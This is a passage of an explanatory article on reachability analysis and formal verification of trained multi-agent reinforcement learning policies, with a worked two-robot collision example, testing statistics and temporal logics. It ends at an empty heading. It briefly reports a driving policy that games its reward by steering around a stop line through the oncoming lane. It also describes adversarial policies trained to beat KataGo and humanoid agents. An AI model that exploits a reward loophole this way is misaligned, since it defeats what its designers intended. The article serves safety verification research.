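# Reachability analysis of trained multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

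## What does it mean to ask whether trained agents can reach a bad state?

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for working out which states a system can enter from given starting states. Engineers use it mainly for safety. They specify which states count as failures, and the analysis either rules them out or finds a path to one. Here the system consists of several agents, such as robots, that learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning, together with their environment. A failure may be a collision, or a deadlock in which every agent waits for another to move.

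### Agents, policies and the joint state

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives information about its situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a policy, the rule that the agent uses to turn observations into actions. The policy is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants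 are tuned during training.

When several agents learn in a shared space, each is part of the others' environment. The best route for one warehouse robot depends on where the other robots go, and all of them are changing their behavior at the same time. Mathematicians call this a game because each participant's outcome depends on what everyone chooses. Whether the agents share a reward or compete makes little difference to this analysis, because rewards shape the policies only during training.

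The joint state of a multi-agent system consists of the states of all the agents and their environment at one moment. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) models how the joint state changes. Each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the joint state, and its policy converts the observation into an action. The current state and the actions of all agents determine which states can come next. The agents then observe the new state and act again. This cycle, in which actions affect later observations, is called the closed loop.

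Some networks also have a memory. A recurrent network stores what it has observed so far in a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and its action depends on both the hidden state and the latest observation. The same environment state can therefore lead to different actions. Hosseini and colleagues track the hidden states along with the state of the environment, because a joint state without them would not be enough to predict what happens next.

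### From a game to a system that runs

While the agents can still choose their actions, the natural questions are about strategy, such as how well one robot can do if the other may do anything. The introductory chapter *Basics of Reachability Analysis* defines the reach set of a controlled system as all the states that some permitted control could bring about. Once training ends and the designers freeze the networks, what each agent observes and remembers determines its action, or the fixed probabilities of its actions if the policy is random. The system's future then depends on where it starts and on any chance or disturbance along the way.

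One can now build up the reachable set step by step. Let R(0) be the set of allowed starting states. A successor of a joint state is any joint state into which the system can pass from it in one step, with the policies as they are. Then R(1) holds every successor of a state in R(0), R(2) holds every successor of a state in R(1), and in general:

R(t+1) = all successors of states in R(t)

The set of states the system can reach within T steps is the union of R(0) through R(T). With no step limit, the union includes R(t) for every step t. The unsafe set U contains the joint states that count as failure. The system is safe for T steps if none of the sets R(0) through R(T) shares a state with U. Otherwise, at least one run leads from an allowed start to failure, and any such run is a counterexample.

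A state may have more than one successor. If a robot is set to advance by 1 but its wheels may slip or overrun by up to 0.1, it could move any distance from 0.9 to 1.1, and R(t+1) includes every resulting position, however unlikely. Other versions of the question assign probabilities to the successors and concern how often the failure occurs.

An ordinary simulation follows one run to its end, from one starting state and under one sequence of disturbances. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a tutorial, describes reachability computation as a breadth-first alternative that advances all the runs together, one step at a time. This takes far more computation than one simulation but can replace infinitely many. The gain is largest when the dangerous behaviour is rare. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small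 example with four modes of operation from 5,000 random starts, and only 6 of the runs entered one particular mode. Their example has just three continuous variables and no neural network.

Sometimes the step-by-step computation also covers all future steps. If every state in a new set already appeared in earlier sets, further steps add no new states, and the computation can stop. According to the tutorial, this may never happen, which is one reason many methods use a fixed number of steps.

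### Two robots on a line

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Two robots face each other on a line with a gap g between them. At each step a robot measures the gap and moves toward the other by

u(g) = max(0, min(1, g − 1)).

The robot thus stays where it is when the gap g is 1 or less. Otherwise it advances by g − 1, which would leave a gap of exactly 1, up to a maximum of 1 per step. This rule can stand in for a trained policy because a tiny neural network computes it exactly. The network needs two ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero: u(g) = ReLU(g − 1) − ReLU(g − 2). The joint state is strictly a pair of positions, but both policies depend only on the gap, so it is enough to follow the gap.

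Suppose first that the partner is parked, so the new gap is g − u(g). If the gap is 2 or more, the moving robot advances by 1, which leaves a gap of at least 1. If the gap is between 1 and 2, it advances by g − 1, which leaves a gap of exactly 1. A robot that starts at a gap of at least 1 therefore never lets the gap fall below 1.

When both robots move at the same time, each measures the same gap and takes the same step, so the new gap is g − 2u(g). The table shows how all starting gaps from 4 to 5 change in both situations.

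| Step | Gaps when the partner is parked | Gaps when both robots move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |

The right-hand column lists R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, computed exactly. Both robots stand still after the second step because u(g) is 0 for every gap of 1 or less. R(3) is therefore the same as R(2), so the computation can stop there, and its result holds for all later steps.

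Let a gap below 0.5 count as a collision. R(2) contains such gaps, so the pair is unsafe. Every starting gap from 4 to 5 shrinks by 2 in each of the two steps, so a gap of 4.2 ends at 0.2, which is a collision, while a gap of 4.8 ends at 0.8, which is not. Of these starting gaps, only those below 4.5 lead to a collision.

Each robot is safe beside a parked partner, but the pair is unsafe when both move at once. Inspecting either policy by itself would not reveal this, because each robot leaves room only for its own step. At a gap of 2.2, a single step of 1 would leave a safe gap of 1.2, but two simultaneous steps leave 0.2. If the robots took turns, each measuring the gap after the other had moved, each would in effect be moving beside a parked partner, and the gap would never fall below 1. Whether a collision is reachable therefore depends on the whole closed loop, and a description of that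 loop must include when the agents act as well as how.

The example also shows that freezing the policies narrows the range of reachable gaps. If each robot could advance by any amount from 0 to 1, the pair could get from the starting gaps to any gap between 0 and 5 in two steps. With the policies frozen, the gap after two steps lies between 0 and 1.

### One decision or a whole run

Much of the research on verifying neural networks addresses the narrower question of whether a network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. A standard case is an image classifier. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) points out that nobody can specify precisely which pictures show a dog, but one can specify precisely that small changes to a picture should not completely alter its classification. Verifying this property means examining a single pass through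 the network. Bollig considers networks that act as controllers particularly challenging because their specifications combine arithmetic with time, such as requiring that a variable that reaches a critical threshold soon fall below it again.

Marzari and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, between step-wise and multi-step verification, and illustrate it with a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The step-wise property is that the network must never select the forward action when an obstacle is straight ahead, even with sensor errors up to a stated size. Checking it requires the network and a range of inputs, but no model of how the robot moves. The multi-step property is that no run from a given set of starts ever enters a collision state. Checking this does require a model of the motion, because the policy's actions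 determine its later inputs. Small deviations can add up, so the robot may still collide even if the policy passes the step-wise test at every moment.

In the two-robot example, the policy passes the step-wise check. A sensible requirement on a single decision is that the robot's own step never brings it closer than 1 to the other robot, so u(g) must not exceed g − 1 for any gap g of 1 or more. The policy satisfies this for all such gaps, and a verifier for single networks would confirm it for both robots. The check misses the collision because it leaves out the second robot's step. This is easy to overlook with several agents, because each network meets its own requirement.

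Only three of the verification methods in Marzari and colleagues' table are multi-step, which reflects how much harder it is to verify a sequence of decisions than a single one. They note that verifying even a single decision is NP-hard, so in the worst case the computation needed for an exact check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A closed loop with several agents contains several networks and runs each of them again at every step.

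### Forward, backward and approximate answers

The computation for the two robots ran forward, from the starting states to every state that can follow. The analysis can also run backward, from the unsafe set to the states from which the given policies lead into it. Forward analysis is suited to checking a known set of starts, such as whether robots released between 4 and 5 apart can collide, while backward analysis is suited to finding which starts are dangerous. When both are exact, they agree on whether a given start leads to failure.

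Exact answers are seldom available. *BURNS* (2025), a paper on backward analysis, describes exact computation as typically intractable for anything more complex than linear or affine systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present quantities, plus a constant in the affine case. The two-robot system can be solved exactly only because it has one dimension and a rule with two bends. Researchers therefore compute approximations, and what a result can be used for depends on the direction of its error. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, while an under-approximation contains only reachable states but may miss some.

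An over-approximation is a computed set that contains all reachable states. If it does not intersect the unsafe set, then no reachable state is unsafe, which Xiang and Johnson (2018) state as a lemma in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*. An intersection does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never enter.

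Both outcomes appear if the robots start between 4.6 and 5 apart. The true gaps after two steps lie between 0.6 and 1, so these starts are safe. A program that can store only ranges with whole-number ends must widen the starts to the range from 4 to 5 to include them all. It then computes gaps from 0 to 1 and cannot exclude a collision. A program that can also store halves widens the starts only to the range from 4.5 to 5 and computes gaps from 0.5 to 1. None of these gaps is below 0.5, so the second program proves safety, even though no real run produces the gaps from 0.5 to just under 0.6.

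Chen and Sankaranarayanan show the same two outcomes in a medical application that uses a conventional switching algorithm instead of a learned policy. They computed the possible blood glucose levels of a patient with an automatically controlled insulin pump. For one setting of the algorithm, the computed set stayed below 260 mg/dl over 24 hours, which proves the bound for their model, but for another setting the analysis could not establish it. The second result doesn't settle whether the patient's glucose could reach 260 mg/dl, because an over-approximation alone doesn't provide a concrete run in which it does.

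A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. A program that uses a correct over-approximation is sound, because it declares a system safe only when the widened set contains no unsafe states. Soundness alone is a weak guarantee, since a program that always answered "unknown" would also be sound. A method is complete if it always gives a definite and correct answer. The whole-number program above is sound but not complete, because it could not confirm that a safe system was safe.

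Testing fails in the opposite way. Falsification is an organised form of testing that deliberately searches for a run that ends in failure. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, classify it as effective at exposing faults but with weaker guarantees than verification. A simulated run that ends in a collision is a real counterexample, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. But a thousand runs without a failure do not prove that untried runs are safe, so declaring the system safe on that basis would be unsound.

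Some versions of the question are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every instance correctly. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof that reachability is undecidable even for systems with three state variables whose velocity is constant within each region of space and changes only at the borders. Hosseini and colleagues find that when neural agents' networks and their environment can be described by linear pieces, a program can in principle always answer a question about a fixed number of steps, but questions without a time limit are undecidable in general. Particular instances may still be easy, as in the example of the two robots.

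Software described as "complete" may be complete only for step-wise questions. Marzari and colleagues list the verifiers Marabou and NeuralSAT as sound and complete for such questions. These tools can determine whether a network ever selects a forbidden action within a region of inputs, but that doesn't make them complete methods for deciding whether two agents will collide.

### From communication protocols to neural agents

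A 1978 paper introduced reachability analysis for communication protocols, the rules by which two devices exchange messages. Each device has a limited number of states and changes state when it sends or receives a message. The analysis lists every combination of device states and messages in transit that can arise from the start, and checks for flaws, such as a combination in which both devices are waiting and no message is on its way. Each combination is a joint state, and the number of joint states was already a problem. Two devices with 100 states each, and up to two messages of ten possible kinds travelling in either direction, allow 100 million combinations.

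In the 1980s, computer scientists developed exhaustive state exploration into model checking, a general technique for verifying programs and digital circuits. Researchers later extended verification to physical motion. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, the formal study of hybrid systems began in the early 1990s. These systems combine continuous change with sudden switches, as a thermostat does. A car's position can take infinitely many values, so researchers could not list every state and instead computed with geometric shapes that each cover infinitely many states.

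Researchers began applying reachability analysis to neural controllers in the late 2010s. Xiang and Johnson studied a single feed-forward network, one without memory, that controls a physical process. Their method alternates between bounding the outputs the network can produce for the current set of states and bounding the states those outputs can lead to. They had in mind controllers that learn from input-output data rather than rewards, and they tried the method on numerical examples. They also cited a slightly earlier result for ReLU controllers of piecewise linear systems.

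Work on several neural agents at once is more recent still. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Akintunde and colleagues developed a method for multi-agent systems, but it handles only networks without memory and properties with a time limit. The 2025 framework by Hosseini and colleagues allows agents with memory and properties without a time limit. They tested it on single-agent and multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks from the public Gymnasium and PettingZoo libraries. Their model of the environment specifies which states can come next but not how likely each one is. Related research on multi-agent reinforcement learning assigns probabilities to these transitions.

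## Why do good training results not answer the question?

By the end of training, agents usually collect high rewards and seldom collide. These results cover only the runs that took place, so a policy with excellent results can still lead into the unsafe set. Reachability analysis covers every possible run from the allowed starts.

### High average returns and rare failures

The return of a run is the total reward an agent collects in it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise the average return, which a rare failure barely changes. Suppose the two robots on the line earn 1 point when they stop without colliding and lose 1 point when they collide, and each run starts from a random gap between 4.4999 and 5.4999. Under the rule u(g), only starts below 4.5 end in a collision. That is one start in 10,000, so the average return is 0.9998 out of a possible 1. About nine in ten batches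 of 1,000 training runs would contain no collisions, and such a batch gives the training algorithm no information about the flaw. Raising the penalty to 100 points would lower the average only to 0.99, and the larger penalty would still have no effect until a run ended in a collision.

Policies with nearly equal average results can have very different worst cases, so choosing by average alone can favor the less robust policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tests policies for four agents navigating an 8-by-8 grid. Policies from ordinary training succeeded in 95.8% of normal runs, but in only 2.5% under the most damaging of 21 disturbances to the agents' observations. Policies trained with such disturbances succeeded in 95.0% of normal runs and 77.5% in their worst setting.

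An agent can have the best average return under attack and still fail catastrophically. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares agents by running each one against more than 2,300 attackers that tamper with its observations. The agent with the highest mean and median return failed catastrophically against some attackers, while another agent had no catastrophic failures.

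The reward may also differ from what the designers care about. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu and penalised them for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane that enters the junction, and the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, a different driving simulator, and found that about 16% were of this kind. More training on the same reward would not remove this behaviour, because the reward does not penalise it.

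Formal checks have also found violations in recurrent policies with high returns, and unsafe regions in a policy trained to a low error by imitation learning.

### How much clean test runs prove

Testing the finished policies separately from training gives a cleaner measurement, but only a statistical one. Let p be the probability that a run ends in failure. If the runs are independent, the probability that N of them all end well is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

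(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the failure rate were above the bound, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, so the result is compatible with 300 failures in a million runs. The two robots with random starts, which collide on average once in 10,000 runs, would complete such a test without a collision 37% of the time.

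In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) illustrate how much testing can be needed with a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its test cars would have to cover at least 100 million miles, and by the formula above, 95% confidence requires about 300 million miles without an accident. The researchers also measured how often trained agents failed. One agent, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay on its feet over 300,000 practice runs, fell about once in 110,000 runs. Nine out of ten tests of 10,000 runs would have missed this failure.

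A directed search can find such failures much sooner. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting positions lead a humanoid agent to fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so they used records from earlier, clumsier versions. They tested the finished agent from the positions the predictor rated most dangerous. The search typically needed 33 runs to find a fall, compared with 110,000 from random starting positions. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. The study tested only single agents, the humanoid and a simulated racing car.

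The 3/N bound also assumes that test runs start the same way as runs in actual use. If a warehouse operator begins placing the two robots between 4.2 and 4.4 apart, every run will end in a collision. The earlier test result was correct only for the old starting positions.

### Partners produce the states that an agent sees

Agents that train together mostly visit the joint states that their own behavior produces. In self-play, the common method in which an agent trains with copies of itself, all the partners behave the same way. A robot on the line that trains only beside a parked partner never reaches a gap below 1, and more tests with that partner would never reveal the collision that occurs when both robots move.

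Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how a driving policy's collision rate changes with its partners. They trained a small network by self-play and tested it on 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training. Among copies of itself, it collided in 1.0% of runs. Among recorded human drivers, it collided in 2.7% of runs and was at fault in 2.1%. The recorded drivers do not react, so some of the other collisions were unavoidable. Adding half an hour of human driving data to training reduced the at-fault rate to 0.7%.

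The failure can also be a deadlock. When Sisask and colleagues placed their cars in CARLA's traffic, a car would sometimes pull out to pass another vehicle and meet one coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither moved again. These deadlocks, along with cars stopping in the middle of tight turns, left the policy blocked in 17% of the test scenarios. Similarly, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, traditional reinforcement learning agents do significantly worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves, according to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026).

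### Opponents trained to cause failure

None of these partners was trying to cause trouble, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied opponents that were. They took humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for simulated contests, froze the policy of one player, the victim, and trained an attacker specifically to beat it. Freezing the victim makes the game an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the attacker, because the frozen policy is part of the environment. The attacker needs to see only the victim's actions, not the numbers inside its network.

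In one contest, a runner must get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% after less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had received. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner stumbled. When the runner was instead given a fixed, false reading of its opponent's position, it won 99% of the games against the same adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games in this contest, so strange behavior alone was not enough. Results were weaker in a sumo contest, in which a player that falls loses, and the adversary regularly beat only some of its victims.

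These victims were mediocre players, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network trained by self-play with a search through possible continuations. Their first adversary tricked the network into ending the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. They blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is well above human level, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly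 before the capture, often until the move before.

These results show that a policy can contain severe failures that an immense number of self-play games never exposed. They do not show that two frozen KataGo programs would reach such a position against each other, because an adversary changes the closed loop and therefore the reachable set. How far the results apply to cooperating robots is less clear. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games, because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving, where a reckless driver can hit a faultless one.

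### Defences against trained opponents

Training against a known attack is a good defense against it. KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its self-play games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and its win rate recovered to 47%.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later version of KataGo with much more training on ring positions. A new adversary beat it in 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The second defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at the same depth of search. The third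 defence replaced the type of neural network, and an adversary still won 78% of games. Deeper search helped in some cases. One adversary's win rate against the nine-round defence fell from 81% at 512 positions per move to 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents, and newer work has tried this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made policies for two-player games harder to exploit than a policy trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of these policies more than half the time. For comparison, *GARIP* (2026) reports that a newly trained opponent won 79% of the time against plain self-play in Connect Four. Fewer defences are available when there are more than two agents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that simple retraining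 is inadequate against its attacks and notes that a stronger, game-theoretic defence applies only to two agents with opposed interests.

Trained opponents are also an imperfect test, because a policy that resists them may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), six cooperating agents share a resource. A score of 1 means that a defector gets no more than its fair share, and an unprotected policy scores 6. Training against a growing pool of learned defectors reduced the score to between 1.2 and 1.5. But the other agents could deter the learned defectors used for this measurement. A crude defector that always claimed the resource got more of it when competition was high.

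### Few collisions, but no arrival

In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained an agent and then ran a formal check. The agent crosses a 6-by-6 grid from one corner to the opposite one while an adversary tries to collide with it. Its policy is a table of values for its moves, not a neural network. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a collision and loses 1 for any step that does neither. A run ends at the goal, at a collision or after 100 steps.

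The hardest adversary was one that also learned. The researchers tried three defences against it. Two added rewards, one based on the distance to the goal and the other on how often the agent had avoided collisions in a given cell. The third made the agent take its second-best move if the best one led into the adversary. After 2,000 practice runs, they built a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state, and used the program PRISM to calculate the agent's chances of reaching the goal.

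| Defence | Collision rate at the end of training | Probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps | Probability of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward based on distance to the goal | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reward based on avoided collisions | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance rule | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The avoidance rule reduced the measured collision rate to zero, but the agent kept dodging the adversary and had no chance of reaching the goal. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues describe the environment as still unsafe in the three cases with a probability of 0, and conclude that none of the four cases is safe for the agent.

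All the properties checked concern arrival, not collision. The chain can't be used to calculate the probability of a collision because it records only the agent's cell, and a collision also depends on the adversary's position. The agent in the second row had an average reward of about 29 points at the end of training, but reaching the goal in a tenth of the runs would earn only 10 points before deductions. Unless the average includes the added reward, the chain does not closely match the trained behaviour.

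### When large-scale simulation is enough

Simulation is now so fast that one might run it until the statistical bound is small enough. Cornelisse and colleagues say current simulators run at 300,000 to 20 million steps per second on a single consumer graphics card. At 30 miles an hour and ten steps per second, the car maker's 300 million clean miles come to 360 billion steps, which would take two weeks at the lower speed and five hours at the higher one. Sisask and colleagues cite a self-play driving system, Gigaflow, that covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting every collision and every departure from the road. Human drivers in the United States have one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, according to figures in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025).

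Simulation is enough for many purposes. Suppose a warehouse can tolerate one minor bump in 1,000 runs, knows from its schedule how the runs will start, and will use exactly the robots it simulated. Then 3,000 runs without a bump in an accurate simulator give 95% confidence that the bump rate is within that limit, and a formal proof would add little. More simulation makes rarer failures measurable, but it does not help when nobody knows how often each starting state will occur, or when the requirement is that no allowed starting state leads to a collision.

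Good training results also don't show how a policy will behave with different partners. Gigaflow's figure of 3 million kilometres comes from an evaluation in which it drove among copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues list its results for CARLA, where the other traffic follows different rules. Gigaflow scored above 90 out of 100 on all three benchmarks there but collided with other vehicles on two of them.

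## How is the question stated precisely?

The question "can the agents collide?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the possible starting states, what counts as a collision, and what everything outside the policies may do. Temporal logics are notations for writing such questions as formulas that describe how a run should unfold over time. A verification program then checks whether the system satisfies the formula.

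The right logic depends on what can still vary once the policies are frozen. In a deterministic environment, only the initial state can vary. In other cases, the environment's behavior may also vary, with or without known probabilities. Sometimes only some of the agents have frozen policies, for example when a human driver or another company's robot shares the space.

### One run from each start

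When the policies and the environment are both deterministic, each start leads to exactly one run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Hosseini and colleagues use a version whose basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as g ≥ 0.5 for the two robots. Operators place these statements in time:

- ○φ: φ holds at the next step.
- □φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
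- ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before it.

The safety requirement for the two robots is

□(g ≥ 0.5)

or in words, "the gap is at least 0.5 at the start and after every step". A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run from every allowed start does. For this formula, that is the same as requiring that the reachable set contain no unsafe state. The two robots satisfy it for starts between 4.5 and 5, but not for starts between 4 and 5.

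A system can fail both a formula and its negation. For starts between 4 and 5, the formula ◇(g < 0.5), "the robots eventually collide", is also false, because the run from 4.8 ends safely. A failed safety check therefore does not show how many runs fail.

With a time limit of two steps, the requirement becomes (g ≥ 0.5) ∧ ○(g ≥ 0.5) ∧ ○○(g ≥ 0.5), where ∧ means "and". This is generally weaker than the unlimited version, but it is equivalent for the two robots because they stand still after the second step.

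The inequalities refer to the actual environment, not to what the agents observe or remember. A true gap of 0.4 violates the formula even if a faulty sensor shows 1.2. The inequalities must also be linear, which is not a limitation when the agents move along a line. But on a warehouse floor, the points within 0.5 of a robot form a disc, which no finite set of linear inequalities can describe exactly. An analyst can enclose the disc in a slightly larger polygon, which keeps a "safe" verdict valid but may cause false alarms at the corners.

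### Unpredictable and random environments

Suppose now that the wheels are unreliable, so each robot moves between 90% and 110% of its intended step. Each starting gap from 4 to 5 then leads to many possible runs. The LTL formula stays the same because it already has to hold for every run. From a gap of 4.8, robots with exact wheels stop 0.8 apart. If both overrun by 10% in both steps, they end 0.4 apart, which is a collision. Within the range from 4 to 5, a collision is now impossible only from gaps of 4.9 or more, and certain from gaps below 4.1.

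This form of the question treats an unlikely failure exactly like a likely one. That makes sense if nobody knows the probabilities, or if an opponent controls the disturbance. If the probabilities are known, a designer may prefer to limit the chance of failure. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express such a limit:

P≤0.001 [◇(g < 0.5)]

In words, "the probability that the gap ever falls below 0.5 is at most 0.001".

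Suppose each robot overruns by 10% with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of everything else, and otherwise moves as intended. From the starts in the table below, both robots attempt two full steps, so there are four chances to overrun, and each overrun reduces the final gap by 0.1. From 4.8, the robots collide only if all four overruns occur, which has probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

| Starting gap | Exact wheels | Wheels off by up to 10% | Probability of collision with random overruns |
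|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | collision | some runs collide | 1 |
| 4.5 | safe | some runs collide | 0.34 |
| 4.6 | safe | some runs collide | 0.052 |
| 4.7 | safe | some runs collide | 0.0037 |
| 4.8 | safe | some runs collide | 0.0001 |
| 4.9 | safe | no run collides | 0 |

The PCTL formula holds for starts of 4.8 and 4.9, but not for the smaller ones. A start of 4.8 is therefore safe with exact wheels, unsafe if any overrun of up to 10% may occur, and acceptable if overruns are rare and independent. Independence matters because if a wet floor caused all four overruns together in one run out of ten, the probability of a collision from 4.8 would be 0.1 instead of 0.0001.

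PCTL also applies the limit to each start separately, whereas a test with random starts measures an average. The robots with random starts in the previous section collided once in 10,000 runs on average, but with exact wheels the probability of a collision from any particular start is either 0 or 1. The PCTL formula is false for the starts just below 4.5, however rare they are. To test the average, an analyst can add an artificial first state from which the system moves to a random start, and check the formula at that state.

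Some systems mix both kinds of uncertainty. The overruns may be random while a dispatcher freely chooses when each robot sets off. Such a system has no single probability of failure, so the usual question is how likely failure is under the worst choices.

### Agents that are safe but never finish

Two robots that never move satisfy every safety formula above if they start far enough apart. The dodging agent of Nouwou Mindom and colleagues had a similar flaw. A complete specification therefore also needs a statement about progress.

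Suppose the two robots must hand over a parcel, for which they have to come within 0.9 of each other, but still no closer than 0.5. The requirement is

□(g ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇(g ≤ 0.9)

With exact wheels and both robots moving, starts between 4.5 and 5 satisfy the safety part. But robots that start 4.95 apart stop 0.95 apart, and neither moves again. This deadlock occurs for every start above 4.9, up to 5, so only starts between 4.5 and 4.9 satisfy the whole requirement. Parking one robot rules out collisions, but it also prevents the handover from any start between 4 and 5, because the other robot stops at a gap of exactly 1.

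Progress can take other forms. A deadline replaces "eventually" with "within k steps". The formula ◇□(g ≤ 0.9) requires the robots to come within 0.9 and stay there. The formula □◇(at base) requires a patrol robot to keep returning to its base.

A failure of progress also needs a different kind of counterexample. A finite run that ends in a collision proves that a collision is possible, but a finite run alone cannot prove that the agents will never arrive, because they might arrive later. That proof requires a run that returns to an earlier joint state and can repeat the same loop forever. The framework of Hosseini and colleagues includes a search for such runs, which are called lassos. In the handover example, the loop is a single state in which the robots stand still 0.95 apart.

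When agents act randomly, "every run arrives" and "the agents arrive with probability 1" are different requirements. For example, two robots at a narrow doorway might each toss a coin at every step to decide whether to go or wait, and get past each other once only one of them goes. They could make the same choice forever, so not every run succeeds. But the probability of n matching choices in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so the robots get through with probability 1, or "almost surely". For avoiding failure, the two requirements are equivalent when the system has finitely many states and actions. A failure happens after a finite number of steps, and any finite sequence of possible random events has a probability above 0, so if any run can fail, the probability of failure is above 0.

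### What a group of agents can force

Suppose robot A keeps its rule u(g), while robot B comes from another manufacturer and may advance by any distance from 0 to 1 at each step. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what an agent or a group can bring about:

⟨⟨B⟩⟩ □(g ≥ 0.5)

This means that B has a strategy that keeps the gap at 0.5 or more, whatever the other agents do. It is true for starts between 4 and 5 because B can stand still. B can also cause a collision by continuing to move after A stops at a gap of 1, so ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ ◇(g < 0.5) is true as well.

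ATL can also distinguish a bad policy from an impossible task. If A may also choose any step from 0 to 1, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ □(g ≥ 0.5) is still false, because A cannot reverse and B can drive into it. Training therefore cannot make A safe beside an arbitrary B unless A can also move backwards. The attacks on frozen policies by Gleave and colleagues address a related probabilistic question, which is how often a free opponent can make a frozen victim fail. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* describes a logic for such questions. For example, the query ⟨⟨ag1, ag2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [◇ goal] returns the highest probability with which two agents can reach a goal if all the others try to minimise that probability.

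ATL refers to agents by name, and according to *No big deal* (2012), the time needed to check an ATL formula is polynomial in the size of the model only if the number of agents is fixed. The paper therefore assigns each agent a role. Agents in the same role are interchangeable, so the next state depends only on how many of them choose each action. For example, ten interchangeable robots that can each go or wait have 1,024 combinations of choices, but only 11 possible counts of how many go. The paper proves that this version of ATL is equivalent to the standard one. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) develops the same idea with examples from sensor networks.

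Wang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that attacked KataGo, brought roles into reachability analysis for multi-agent reinforcement learning. They state the question in a multi-role strategy logic, which refers to roles instead of named agents. They then translate it into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

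### Two aircraft and their pilots

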